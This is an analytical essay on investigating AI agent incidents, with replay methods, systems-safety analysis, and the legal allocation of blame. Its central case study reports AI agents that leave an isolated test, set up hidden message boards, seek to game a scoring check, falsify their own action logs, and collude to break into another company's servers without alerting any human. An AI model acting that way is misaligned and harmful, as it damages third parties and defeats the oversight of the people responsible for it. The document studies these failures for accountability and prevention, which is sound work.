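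Small omissions can spoil a replay even on a system that investigators fully control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, which would normally be reassuring. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 when it was 20 per cent. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed every difference. The final grades never changed, so comparing only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program in place of a model, and a real agent might react more strongly to such differences.

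Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want investigators to measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run, and to publish the result. They also warn against changing an agent's history without changing its environment to match. If an investigator edits the log to remove the agent's deletion of the orders but leaves the orders missing from the database, the replay tests a situation that could not have arisen.

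Because outcomes vary randomly, replay requires many runs. To distinguish a failure rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent with the usual statistical standards, an investigator needs about 80 runs with the change and 80 without it. Doing this at each of 66 steps would take more than 10,000 runs. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. With 20 irrelevant steps and independent tests at the 95 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to matter. If that step comes late in the run, an investigator could mistake it for the point of commitment.

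Replays can show how much correcting a step lowers the failure rate, but they may not show whether the correction would have prevented a particular failure. Suppose it lowers the rate from 80 per cent to 40. Out of 100 runs, 80 would fail without the correction and 60 would succeed with it. At most 20 of those 60 would have succeeded anyway, so the correction would prevent between 40 and 60 of the 80 failures. The chance that it would have prevented the failure under investigation is therefore between 50 and 75 per cent, and further replays cannot narrow that range unless they also reproduce the original run's random choices. This uncertainty matters to a customer claiming compensation for one lost database, though not to a company choosing repairs.

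Finally, investigators can only vary what is in the run. With the trajectory of the Kiro outage, they could test whether narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, or whether a different model would also have attempted it. They could not replay the engineer's decisions, or find out whether a second reviewer would have noticed the problem at the end of a long shift. To learn who gave the role such broad permissions, or why Amazon had not required a second approval, they would need permission histories, internal messages and interviews.

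## Systems analysis of AI agent incidents

STPA and CAST can address questions that replay does not answer, such as why a company carried on after a warning. Safety researchers have begun to apply both methods to AI, mostly to hypothetical incidents. In July 2026, however, OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Enough is public about that incident for a partial CAST analysis.

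### STPA on imagined incidents

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius considers an AI company that lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness run research experiments on confidential code. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius concentrates on one loss, the theft of the code, and examines how each command in the control structure could become unsafe. Some of the results concern the agent, which might store information in files to preserve it through a memory reset. Others concern people, such as the team in charge, who might be slow to shut the agent down after an attempted theft.

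Mylius argues that unstructured methods, such as the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks, may miss such causes. This is plausible, since people at a workshop on rogue AI would more readily think of an agent stealing code than of a team hesitating to stop it. A proper test would give two teams the same scenario, let only one use STPA, and compare the causes they list. To indicate the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google estimated, with the benefit of hindsight, that doing this in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

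Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They examined each part of a simple control loop, including the controller's rules, its process model and its sensors, and listed how the characteristics of AI could make that part go wrong. They then tried out the list on an AI system that monitors chats for an intelligence agency. Their approach recognizes that a hazard can arise even when every AI component behaves exactly as its developers trained it to, and that control can weaken gradually with no single moment of failure, both of which a search for a malfunction could miss.

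CAST has been used less. *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's SEI, describes a research project that applies it to AI incidents. But nobody seems to have published a full CAST analysis of a real incident involving an AI agent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment.

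The most detailed account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

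OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most were looking more for information about how OpenAI would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had found another way to produce the right answers. Judging by what they wrote and did, they held back from submitting these answers because they expected an automated check to read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for information about the check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers.

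METR used an AI tool to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tool classified 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The scoring was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records were for about 30. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, so the figures support METR's interpretation but don't rule out OpenAI's.

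Each investigator saw a different part of the incident:

| Investigator | Main evidence | What the evidence could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded events from the attack | Which model was responsible, who was running it and why |
| METR and Redwood Research | The message board and about 1,300 agents' records, with their written reasoning | How training led to the behaviour, and why OpenAI's safeguards and staff did not stop it |
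| OpenAI | All of this except Hugging Face's own logs, plus training records, security alerts and its own staff | Whether its account of its own decisions is complete, since outsiders cannot check |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a model with downloadable weights and reconstructed the events in hours. METR's team ran into similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them.

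METR's evidence was unusually rich, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI. Most of the records were far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of the log of their own actions in at least 96 of the records. All the cases METR found were small tests, but investigators of factory accidents do not face this problem, because a worn brake cannot alter the maintenance log.

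### Which controls failed

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began using a shared service as a message board, leaving notes for one another. Around 26 May an internal team saw one agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a similar board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

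A control structure based on these public facts has at least six levels:

| Level | Constraint that failed | What went wrong | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Stay within the task and leave other people's systems alone | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings | Would different training have prevented the attack? |
| Evaluation environment | Keep the agents apart and off the internet | A shared service gave them a way to communicate and to reach outside | Did anyone test the rebuilt service against the behaviour seen in June? |
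| Monitoring | Detect an escape in time to stop it | Automated monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these runs | Why did it focus on internal coding agents instead? |
| Researchers and responders | Stop a test when agents break out of it | The June run continued, and tests resumed in July | Who could order a stop, and what did they know? |
| Company management | Get warnings to people who can act on them | Leaders of incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board | What happened to the observations from May and June? |
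| Outside bodies | Learn of dangerous failures and check the company's precautions | No outside body is known to have stepped in before the attack | Did OpenAI have to report the earlier events to anyone? |

Hugging Face's own control structure had weaknesses, which the company has since repaired, but its monitoring detected the intrusion before OpenAI's did. An alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, led OpenAI to the agents. The alert concerned their activity on OpenAI's own systems.

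In early July, OpenAI identified a compromised service as the root cause of the outage, wiped the messages and closed the route that the agents had used. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the service but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. It says it had trained the research agents while the earlier message board existed, so they may have learned the habit there.

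A defender of linear methods could fairly reply that OpenAI stopped at too shallow a cause. The control structure suggests why it did. Responders had identified a message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise in early July that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Without that information, the outage looked to them like an ordinary security flaw in one service.

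OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Suspicious activity may have looked like part of the test because the agents' task was to hack things. If so, a written rule about which behaviour must end a test would help more than telling staff to be more careful. OpenAI now plans to introduce such rules and to clarify who may pause or terminate an activity.

The agents also had no obvious way to raise an alarm. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one that took part gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found only three to six agents in the records that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that they had nobody to tell, but they did not look for a way to report the attack. A reporting channel would be easy to add, and researchers could test whether agents use it. It would also give agents with an impossible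 task an alternative to cheating. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The two kinds of analysis also lead to different repairs for the agents' mistaken belief about scoring. If OpenAI had told the agents how it scored them, many might have submitted the answers they already had instead of attacking Hugging Face. That change would pass the but-for test for the attack, but OpenAI would then have received false measurements of what its models could do, possibly without noticing.

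### One decisive step among hundreds of agents

The usual test for a decisive step is whether correcting it turns failure into success. This test does not suit an agent that was given an impossible task and should have reported failure. An investigator could instead look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the break-in.

If the first message on the main board had not appeared on the evening of 8 July, another agent would probably have posted one. That message is an obvious candidate for the cause, but singling it out raises the same problem as the case of the two hunters, here with hundreds of agents. Other agents had already been using a different board for about five hours, and agents kept discovering the possibility for themselves.

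A better candidate is the morning of 11 July, when one agent first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90. But other agents were already working towards the same goal and might have succeeded later. A replay could in principle show how often they would have, but after the incident OpenAI cut off access to the main model for both its own researchers and METR. Hugging Face has also fixed the weaknesses, so investigators would need to rebuild its old systems to run the replay.

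A rough calculation shows why correcting one agent may achieve little. Suppose that 700 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰. It barely changes if one agent drops out, but it falls sharply if something reduces every agent's chance:

| Change | Each agent's chance | Chance that at least one gets in |
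|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99.912% |
| One agent drops out | 1% | 99.911% |
| Every agent's chance falls tenfold | 0.1% | 50% |
| Every agent's chance falls a hundredfold | 0.01% | 7% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the real agents were not independent because they shared what they found, so one success could let hundreds in. But a hundredfold reduction may be realistic. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attempting ExploitGym could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of its commercial products. This suggests that setup had a large effect, although the experiment measured the agents' behaviour in a new test, not the chance of another break-in.

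Individual agents and steps still matter. Hugging Face needed the exact sequence of actions to know what to repair. Some agents had far more influence than others. One handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, so removing it might have disrupted the search for ways to cheat without preventing the break-in.

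Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis tool had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why. The attack then declined, partly because it had produced little of use to the agents. This is modest evidence that shutting down the whole test at any earlier point would have worked, which makes the decisions of late June and early July more important than any single step by an agent.

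### What STAMP cannot easily describe

STAMP works best when an analyst can say what a controller is trying to achieve and what it believes about the process. For an AI model, the evidence for both is mostly written reasoning, which may not match whatever produced the action. The Hugging Face incident also involved hundreds of agents with nobody in overall charge, and it raised the issue of alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people want. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or with no single controller, and that it does not address alignment.

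This is a serious limit, but analysts have to infer people's beliefs too, often from memories that the accident has distorted. The crew of the *Vincennes* sincerely remembered a descent that never happened. The agents wrote their reasoning at the time, so investigators could compare it with the agents' messages and actions. Their belief in the automated check, for example, explains why they kept working on ways to deceive it even though they already had the answers. Some constraints also don't depend on the agents' goals, such as a requirement that the environment keep them off the internet.

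The controls that the agents created for themselves are harder to represent. The agents assigned one another work and adopted rules for vetoing risky actions. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. An analyst who drew the control structure from OpenAI's organisation chart would leave out these relationships. The analyst could add them using the message board, but they changed from hour to hour, and a CAST diagram normally shows a fairly stable structure.

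A finished analysis can also give false reassurance, especially if an organisation carries out risk management as an end in itself, as *Unsafe at any AUC* warns. Mylius's study shows how this could happen. The hazards it lists include an agent setting up unauthorised communication channels, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did. But it leaves out testing before deployment and counts only losses to the AI company, whereas the 2026 agents were in a test and attacked somebody else. A company with this analysis on file could have felt well prepared. Mylius presents it as a demonstration and notes that a full version might consider other people's losses, so the fault would lie with a company that treated it as complete.

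*Unsafe at any AUC* itself recommends systems safety and criticises developers for relying on the performance of individual components. Its warning is therefore a reason to keep checking the controls after the analysis, as the last step of CAST requires. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour in an agent's reasoning, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. It says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. Unannounced drills with unfamiliar behaviour would be a better test.

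The main practical difficulty is that the company holds most of the evidence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a coding agent inside an AI company and identifies where public information runs out for each. METR's investigation was similarly limited, by agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the agreed questions excluded the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important was removed without a note in the text. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to grant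 "NTSB-level access" instead.

As a result, there is much less evidence about the managers than about the agents. A CAST analyst would also need internal messages and interviews with the people who let the tests continue. Outside bodies may not be able to demand this evidence. For example, European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

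Voluntary access can still achieve a good deal. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and expanded their access from about 285 agents' records to 1,300. METR has also called for broader investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address it. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep would help, but investigators would also need records of staff decisions and security alerts.

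A linear analysis would lack the same evidence, but its readers might be less likely to notice. The agents' records alone could support a convincing chain of events from the first message to the break-in, with no sign that anything is missing. A control structure includes OpenAI's managers, so readers can see which questions about them remain unanswered.

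## From cause to blame: investigators, courts and shares of fault

METR's investigators did not settle whether OpenAI was at fault for the break-in at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over it in November 2026, so a court may have to decide. The court would need rules about how people and companies ought to behave as well as a list of causes, and the choice of rule can change who pays.

### How a cause becomes a fault

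The invented robot accident can illustrate the main rules. People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, like the fitter who bypassed the gate switch and never restored it. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose restoring the switch would have cost $100, and leaving it bypassed created a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so the fitter should have restored it.

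Product defect law focuses more on the product than on anyone's conduct. The robot left the factory with its speed limit set at twice the proper value, so in many countries the technician could claim against its maker without showing that a programmer was careless. Foreseeability limits both kinds of claim, because people are generally not liable for harm that nobody could have expected. In Wanda Holbrook's case, the judge found that the integrator had foreseen that somebody might climb the low wall.

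Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility into percentages. Suppose the technician's loss is $100,000, and a jury assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the technician, 30 to the robot's maker and 50 to the fitter's firm. The technician can recover $80,000. In some places each company owes only its own share. In others the technician can collect the whole $80,000 from either company, which must then recover the other company's share from it. If the fitter's firm is bankrupt, the technician gets $30,000 under the first rule and $80,000 under the second.

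A jury has no formula for these percentages. It weighs how much each party contributed to the accident together with how badly each behaved. The percentages therefore differ from the Shapley shares that an engineer might calculate for an agent's steps, although the two look alike.

### Three accounts of the 737 MAX

The findings on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes depended partly on who was investigating. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018, a false reading triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

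The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. They did not record everything that happened, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew the full details.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air Flight 610 crash, which World of Aviation reproduces. Some concern Boeing, which relied on a single sensor, misjudged how pilots would react and left MCAS out of the manuals. Others concern a repair shop that miscalibrated the sensor, an incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulties with checklists and manual flying. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) calls Boeing the catalyst in its summary, but the investigators' definition of a contributing factor, which is close to ICAO's, does not rank the factors.

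Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. Their probable cause, as quoted by Flightradar24, names only MCAS and the false sensor reading that triggered it. The NTSB (2023) agreed that MCAS had played a central role but disputed much of the rest:

| | Indonesia, on flight 610 | Ethiopia, on flight 302 | NTSB, on flight 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the sensor was wrong | A repair shop had miscalibrated it | Electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production | Something hit it, most likely a bird |
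| MCAS | Several of the nine factors | The probable cause | Part of the cause |
| Crew | One of the nine factors | Absent from the probable cause | Could have recovered by following existing procedures |

The cause of the sensor's false reading affects blame, even though MCAS would have reacted the same way in either case. An electrical fault from production would be another failure by Boeing, but nobody would be to blame for a bird strike. The NTSB had given the Ethiopian investigators its evidence for a bird strike, and they left it out of their report. The NTSB also complained that they had added new material without giving it the chance to comment that Annex 13 requires.

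Both sides had interests to protect. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and its transport ministry oversaw the investigators. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thought the Ethiopian report "smacks of" an attempt to hide failings by the crew and the airline, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The NTSB represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft, and Boeing's engineers were its technical advisers. But French investigators also favoured the bird strike explanation and wanted more attention to the crew, and France had no obvious reason to protect Airbus's main competitor. In 2019, the NTSB had also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The NTSB's account of the sensor failure seems better supported.

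Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role than the design. That view is hard to accept as a judgement about blame. The Ethiopian pilots did leave the engines at take-off power, so the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand after they had switched off its motor. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators should study this, because other pilots can learn from it. But three crews are known to have faced this failure in flight, and two of them lost the aircraft. A design that depends on pilots doing better than that is a bad one, even if recovery was possible.

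Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on flight 302, feared that the investigators' dispute would make people doubt the primary cause. The dispute had little effect on who paid, because Boeing had accepted liability for compensating the families of the flight's victims in November 2021, more than a year before the dispute became public.

### Tempe: the operator in court

The criminal case after the Uber crash in Tempe concerned only the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

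Prosecuting the operator is defensible, because streaming a television show while responsible for a moving car clearly falls short of an ordinary standard of care. The decision not to charge Uber is harder to justify, given the management failings the NTSB later described. The prosecutor cleared Uber, with little public explanation, about eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation.

Criminal law also makes such cases easier to bring against individuals than against companies. Arizona prosecutors generally have to tie a company's offence to its directors or senior managers. At Uber, many people made the relevant decisions over several months, whereas video showed the operator's inattention.

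### Benavides v. Tesla: a third of the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped a phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

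Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving McGee, who had settled separately, with 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards against Tesla, from which the jury's estimate of the total losses follows:

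| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation in all | About $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |

Tesla, found one-third at fault, owes about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending when outside groups filed briefs in July.

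Three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They must mean three times Tesla's share of the compensation, since three times the full amount would be more than the jury awarded. This cap would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

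The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The robot's worn brake raised a similar problem, because the answer depended on which brake the investigator compared it with. The Tesla may not look defective compared with an ordinary 2019 car, but it looks much worse compared with a Tesla that would not run Autopilot on that road. The second comparison seems fairer, because drivers of ordinary cars have no Autopilot to over-trust, but it does not show that the restriction would have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator.

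### The moral crumple zone

The operator in Tempe may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it. The human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

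The claim has two parts, that the person had little control and that the person took the blame anyway. The accidents here support them unevenly:

| Accident | How much control the nearest human had | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Could have braked in time, but had a task that people do badly | The operator has a conviction, and Uber paid a settlement |
| Tesla, Key Largo | Had left the steering to Autopilot, but was pressing the accelerator and could have taken over | The driver got most of the fault, and Tesla the $243 million award |
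| Lion Air flight 610 | Did not know that MCAS existed | Commentators blamed the pilots, and Boeing paid |
| Therac-25 | Could not see that the machine was set wrongly | The maker first told hospitals to disable a key that operators used |

The Lion Air pilots best fit Elish's description of limited control, yet Boeing bore most of the cost. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge of deceiving regulators about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the regulator about training. A jury acquitted him. His lawyers had called him a scapegoat, which suggests that a manufacturer's employees, and not only operators, can become crumple zones.

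Operators tend to bear the criminal blame but not the compensation, because injured people sue whoever can pay, and operators seldom can. Elish's argument therefore seems strongest for criminal charges, dismissals and the wording of a probable cause, and weak for compensation. It also has to be applied carefully to cases like Key Largo, where McGee had a good deal of control and a jury could reasonably assign most of the fault to him without protecting Tesla.

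In accidents involving AI agents, the nearest human is often someone who approved an action. Amazon placed the failure with that person when it called the Kiro outage "user error". A company could have a perverse incentive to add an approval button, because the button gives it someone to blame. An investigator can check whether the approval involved real review by looking at how many requests the person received in an hour, how long each stayed on screen and how often anyone refused one.

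### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Makers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates they control. In Holbrook's case, Judge Jarbou had to decide whether a robot's program was part of a product, a question the directive largely settles in the EU.

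Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
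- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would help claimants like those who sued Toyota, who had found defects in the throttle software but no trace of them in the car, but they would also increase the risk that a company pays for a fault that did not cause the harm. The maker of an AI agent could try to rebut a presumption by replaying the run and showing that a corrected version fails just as often. The claimant would then need access to the model to check the test.

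The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the maker has, so a vendor that routinely deletes an agent's logs after 30 days may have nothing left to disclose. The claimant could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, but would have to persuade the court without the most useful evidence that a defect was likely.

The directive also divides responsibility differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and a third party's carelessness both caused the harm, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the third party. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed about $129 million in compensation on the jury's figures, instead of $42.6 million. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so the total would have been lower than the actual award.

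Many AI agent failures fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs might have a claim, but the online shop that lost 300 orders and Hugging Face would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law instead.

### California's case against OpenAI

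California's lawsuit concerns a danger to the public more than one company's losses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of money the company made unlawfully, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

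The main argument is about foreseeability. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. The warnings in May and June support this claim, because they made a similar escape in July unsurprising. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company was harder to foresee, but a court may decide that OpenAI needed to foresee only the general kind of harm.

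The state also writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because Hugging Face is a private company, these other incidents probably help the state argue that the danger is a public one, though the figure does not show how serious they were. California's claim that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face needs checking, because OpenAI later said that an alert about its internal systems led it to the agents. Either version would leave a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

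OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out when other major AI firms had faced similar challenges, and described "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). METR has given the first point some support, telling Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

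A California law passed in 2025 bars OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that its agents acted on their own, as Lotz (2026) explains in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, an article on an earlier suit by a public interest law group. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to other people's fault. The law helps prevent them from using the AI model itself as a crumple zone by shifting blame to something that cannot pay damages or go to prison.

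Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group behind the earlier suit, makes a more difficult argument. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. It is unsettled whether a court will treat that as knowledge or attribute it to the company. California avoids this question by focusing on what OpenAI's people knew and did.

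### Learning and liability

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had been more open with METR, which had agreed not to investigate OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A company that expects to be sued has an obvious reason to prefer an investigation with such limits, and the lawsuit may make other developers more reluctant to invite outside investigators.

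Aviation has tried to reduce this conflict by protecting what people report. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. Denmark went further with a 2001 law that let air traffic controllers report confidentially and without punishment. Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the country's air traffic service, wrote that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. This is good evidence that fear had kept controllers from reporting, though the law also made reporting compulsory, which must explain part of the increase. The figures do not measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

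The 737 MAX case suggests that no-blame investigations need not let responsible people escape. Indonesia's investigators did not assign blame, but on the day they published their findings, the US regulator revoked the certificate of the shop that had repaired the sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Prosecutors and the families' lawyers pursued Boeing separately. After Tempe, the NTSB documented Uber's failings in detail, but prosecutors did not act on them. At Lohatlha, where one army board handled both cause and liability, the full report seems never to have come out, and that secrecy did more to prevent accountability than any rule against blame.

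A workable compromise is to protect what people tell safety investigators but not what machines record. The OpenAI staff who let the June test continue would have more reason to explain why if nobody could use their interviews to sue or dismiss them. California's lawyers could still obtain the security alerts, the agents' logs and the records of who had authority to stop the test. Companies might try to shield damaging facts by mentioning them first in a protected interview, so the protection should cover only the statement itself, not other evidence of the same facts.

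Some people will still avoid punishment under this arrangement because the only evidence against them is what they said in confidence. That is a real loss for the victims, but it is easier to justify if investigators publish what they learn and someone else has the power to make the company pay.
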